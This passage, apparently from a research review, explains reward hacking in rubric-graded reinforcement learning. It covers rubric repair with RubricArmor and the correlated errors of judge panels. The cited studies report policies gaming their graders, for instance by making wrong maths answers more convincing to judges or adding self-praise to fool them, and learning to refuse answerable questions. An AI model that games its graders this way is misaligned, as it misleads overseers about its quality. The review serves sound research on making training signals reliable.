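Their method, RubricArmor, has a language model write an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but contains a serious flaw. Another call to the model, without access to the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious. The model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the flawed answer loses marks and a final review approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a revision.

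The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Most of the gain depended on having the model write actual flawed answers, because accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible flaws. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from longer rubrics.

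They then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written in one step | Best alternative | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
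| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor's lead over the best alternative is only 0.3 to 1.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training rewards and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the two may share some errors. The study didn't track whether the training score diverged from an independent score over time. It shows that better rubrics can produce better policies, but provides only indirect evidence that repairing rubrics prevents reward hacking.

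Revising a rubric takes extra model calls before training, but developers can reuse the finished rubric throughout training. Each round that ends in a revision needs at least six calls, because the flawed answer, the flaw and the revised rubric all need checking. A rubric revised in all seven rounds would therefore take at least 42 calls, although more than half of the requests stopped early. Wrongly confirming a flaw can add a bad criterion, which the policy would then learn to satisfy.

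### Updating a rubric during training

A repair made in advance covers only the flaws that the attacking model finds, so some methods change the rubric as the policy changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Rezaei and colleagues that compares the policy's answers with reference answers and turns the differences into new criteria. Another method, by Ding and colleagues, trains the policy and a rubric-writing model together.

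These methods can respond to tricks that nobody predicted, but only after the policy starts using them. They also add to the judge's work during training, because a person or model has to compare answers and write the new criteria.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that the rubric and policy can form a feedback loop, and that the criteria can drift from their original purpose. A rising score also becomes harder to interpret, because the same answer may earn a different score after the rubric changes. Developers would need a fixed test outside the loop to tell improvement from drift.

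### Criteria for what an answer should avoid

If rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, adding penalties for mistakes seems an obvious remedy. In the bicarbonate example, the dangerous answer leads 0.51 to 0.49 with the pitfall criterion and would lead 0.61 to 0.39 without it.

The available experiment found no benefit from pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with these criteria and another without them, and both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the model that wrote the rubrics was poor at predicting which mistakes the policy would make. HealthBench may also have missed a benefit, since it gives most of its weight to what an answer includes.

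Other researchers write penalties for tricks they have already seen. He et al. noticed policies adding long evaluations of their own work that could fool the judge, so they added criteria against such behaviour. The same criteria can apply to every prompt, but people have to write them, and they cover only known tricks.

A general criterion, such as "contains no false statements", would cover mistakes nobody had predicted. But the judge would have to check every claim, and a long answer may contain dozens. Zhou found that judges often accept plausible errors even in short solutions to school maths problems, so a policy could still earn the credit by making its false statements more convincing.

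## When a panel of judges helps

Adding more judges can help catch false statements that a policy has made convincing to one judge, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Both human and automated graders share many of their mistakes.

### What averaging can remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, build on a standard formula from statistics. Suppose that J judges score an answer, that each judge's errors have a variance of σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in the judges' average score then has a variance of

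σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/J, so nine judges cut the typical error to a third. If the errors are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. For positive values in between, the variance never falls below ρσ², however large the panel. The formula also gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

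| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Any number | No limit | Below 5 | Below 2.5 | Below 1.7 |

Training already averages out random errors that vary from one grading to the next, so a panel helps more when a judge rewards the same quirk every time. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, an undeserved bonus of 0.1 raised a phrase from 2% to about 5% of a policy's answers. A judge that gives the phrase a bonus of 0.5 would raise its share to about 75%. Averaging that judge's scores with those of four judges that give no bonus brings the bonus back down to 0.1 and the share to about 5%. If all five judges give the 0.5 bonus, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the share stays at about 75%.

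### Two examiners, one mark

Medical schools often assign two examiners to the same performance. In the physicians' examination that McManus and colleagues studied, the two marked independently. Some schools ask them to discuss the performance and agree on a mark, so one examiner can sway the other.

Faherty and colleagues tested this second practice with 12 experienced examiners. Each marked recordings of a good, an average and a weak performance alone, then watched them again with a partner and agreed on a mark out of 100. The pairs' marks varied less than the individual marks, with the standard deviation falling from 6.9 to 4.3 points for the average performance and from 7.7 to 5.5 for the weak one. Two examiners failed the average performance when marking alone, but none of the six pairs did.

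The paired examiners did not simply compromise when they agreed on marks. Their agreed marks for the weak performance averaged 34.0, whereas their separate marks had averaged 28.8. For the good performance, discussion reduced the standard deviation only from 10.5 to 9.9. Averaging each pair's separate marks would have reduced it to 8.2.

More extroverted examiners changed their marks less when working in a pair (a correlation of −0.81), which suggests that they held firm while their partners gave way. With 12 examiners and five personality traits tested, this is only a hint, and some of the changes may have come from seeing the recordings twice. The pairs were more consistent, but there was no correct mark to show whether they were also more accurate. Examiners who mark independently can't influence each other, but they also can't point out what the other missed.

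### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. each studied whether several reward models could resist reward hacking better than one. The simplest rule for combining the models' scores is to average them. A worst-case rule uses only the lowest score, and a variance-penalized rule subtracts points when the models disagree. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
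|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, scored correctly | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Poor, overrated by two models | 10, 9, 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Poor, overrated by all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two cautious rules reject the second answer, which the average would rank above the good one. But an excellent answer that one model underrates could get the same three scores, and then rejecting it would be a mistake. All three rules choose the third answer.

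According to Afrin and Shihab's review, the 2023 studies found that ensembles often reduced reward hacking. They helped more when their members differed before reward-model training than when the differences arose only during it. Some failures remained because every member made the same error, which the policy could still exploit.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining judges' scores by having five judges pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. A very small model wrote the answers, so even a perfect judge could have found a right answer for only 37% of the problems. Averaging the five scores selected a right answer for 10.0% of the problems. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules each did so for 10.8%, and the single judge that had done best on other problems did so for 7.5%. None of these differences from averaging was statistically clear.

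A panel of five judges beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points overall and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. This supports using an ensemble but gives little reason to prefer a complicated rule for combining the scores.

### Judges from different companies

An obvious way to vary a panel is to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much models differ in their mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

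*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This affects grading because judges favour models that resemble them. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Judges also favoured similar models outside their family, and the preference remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

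*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

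Picking the best judge requires labelled examples, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice for a developer who has none. The majority was also more reliable when the panel was unanimous. It was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the rest. But because the judges share errors, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

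Using one judge per family did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Even with correct labels to set the weights, the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation may be overstated, because if the reference label for a pair is wrong, three judges that all choose the better answer count as making the same error. Judges this accurate make few errors, so mislabelled pairs could account for a large share of them.

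Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak judges, at 0.07 on average, so adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three-company panel. On a second dataset, though, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number measures how independent the errors are, so a panel can score well on it simply because its members make different errors.

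### Three judges and the same wrong answers

All these studies used fixed answers. Zhou had three judges grade a policy's answers before and after it trained on its own verdicts. This training made its wrong answers more convincing. The table gives the share of wrong answers to school maths problems that the judges accepted in one of three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
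| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three, if independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |
| All three, observed | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If the three judges' decisions had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted about 24% before training (0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764). All three actually accepted 44%, so the unanimous panel was only slightly stricter than Llama alone, which accepted 48%.

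After training, judges with these acceptance rates would together have passed 47% of the wrong answers even if their errors had been independent. So much of the panel's decline came from each judge becoming easier to fool, which less correlated errors would not have prevented. The panel now accepted about 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. Averaged over all three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

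A different voting rule could not have fixed this. Under any ordinary rule, such as a majority, a weighted vote or unanimity, an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, so a rule that accepts anything must accept an answer that every judge accepts. Unanimity is therefore the strictest of these rules, and the 55% that passed it would pass the others too. A developer could invent a rule that rejects unanimously accepted answers, but it would also reject the right answers that every judge recognizes.

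Zhou proves a related result for training. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, then making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the acceptance rate under any of these rules. The proof assumes that the judges' verdicts have nothing in common except their response to plausibility, so it does not apply to a panel in which one judge has evidence that a plausible answer is wrong.

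Zhou then used the unanimous panel as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy earned a reward only when all three judges accepted its answer, so it learned errors that convinced judges in general.

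The panel was more useful on programs written by a policy that had not had such training. Three judges together accepted 16% of the wrong programs, compared with 26% for the strictest judge alone. That was still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

### A jury that shared a doubt

The judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies trained with strict judges had learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states. Yue and Vance then tried a jury of five judges that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. They set the thresholds so that the jury accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers, the same share as the single judges had.

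The jury did better than its members by the usual measure, which is how often a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The jury did so 96% of the time for Qwen's answers, compared with 90% to 94% for single judges, and 90% of the time for Llama's, compared with 82% to 87%. But it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states for Qwen and 10 of the 12 for Llama. After training, Qwen refused 85% of the new questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known, and Llama refused 95%, about as many as with the worst single judges.

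The jury failed because its members rejected many of the same right answers. Yue and Vance compared four of the judges and found that when any one of them rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A vote can overrule a mistake that only one judge makes, but it turns a mistake that most of the judges share into a consistent rule, which a policy can easily learn.

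A more lenient jury looked better, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it. When it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a looser setting, it rejected far fewer right ones, including only two of the 12 capitals for Qwen and four for Llama. Four may still be too many, because rejecting that many led Llama to refuse 85% of the capitals in their experiment with a strict hand-set grader.

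### Choosing the members and paying for them

A panel is most useful against errors specific to one grader, such as an examiner's unusual severity or a judge's liking for a particular phrase. To reduce errors that several graders share, its members need to work from different information or in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives a small example. Models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. On one benchmark, the rate of shared errors between two specifications was 10.1% when both used the same formal language and 5.7% when they used different ones. On another, it fell only from 25.2% to 21.9%.

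A larger gain comes from adding a judge that solves the problem itself. When Zhou made a judge solve each maths problem before comparing answers, it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. But the panel can lose this advantage, depending on its voting rule. After training, the ordinary Qwen and Gemma judges each accepted more than 90% of wrong answers, so at least 82% of wrong answers must have passed both. In a majority vote of three, those answers would be accepted even if the judge that solved the problems rejected them.

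Giving the checker a veto solves that problem, but the other judges then add little, because they can only reject more answers, including right ones. After training, Llama accepted about 65% of right answers, so a unanimous panel that included it could accept no more than that. A checker that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers accepted 97%. Where a reliable independent check exists, using it alone may take less compute and work better.

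A panel multiplies the amount of grading, which limits when it is worth using. Five judges grading separately in one of Yue and Vance's runs would produce up to 153,600 verdicts. With the error correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, five judges are worth about two independent ones, and going from five to nine adds only about 0.2 of an independent judge.

A developer can find out in advance whether a panel is worth this cost by comparing the judges' scores with trusted grades on some answers. The scores alone are not enough, because three judges may all give a 9 to an answer whose true quality is 9 or to one whose true quality is 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can tell these cases apart without outside evidence or further assumptions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 labelled items, far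 fewer than the grades in one training run. The developer would have to repeat the check on new answers as the policy changes.
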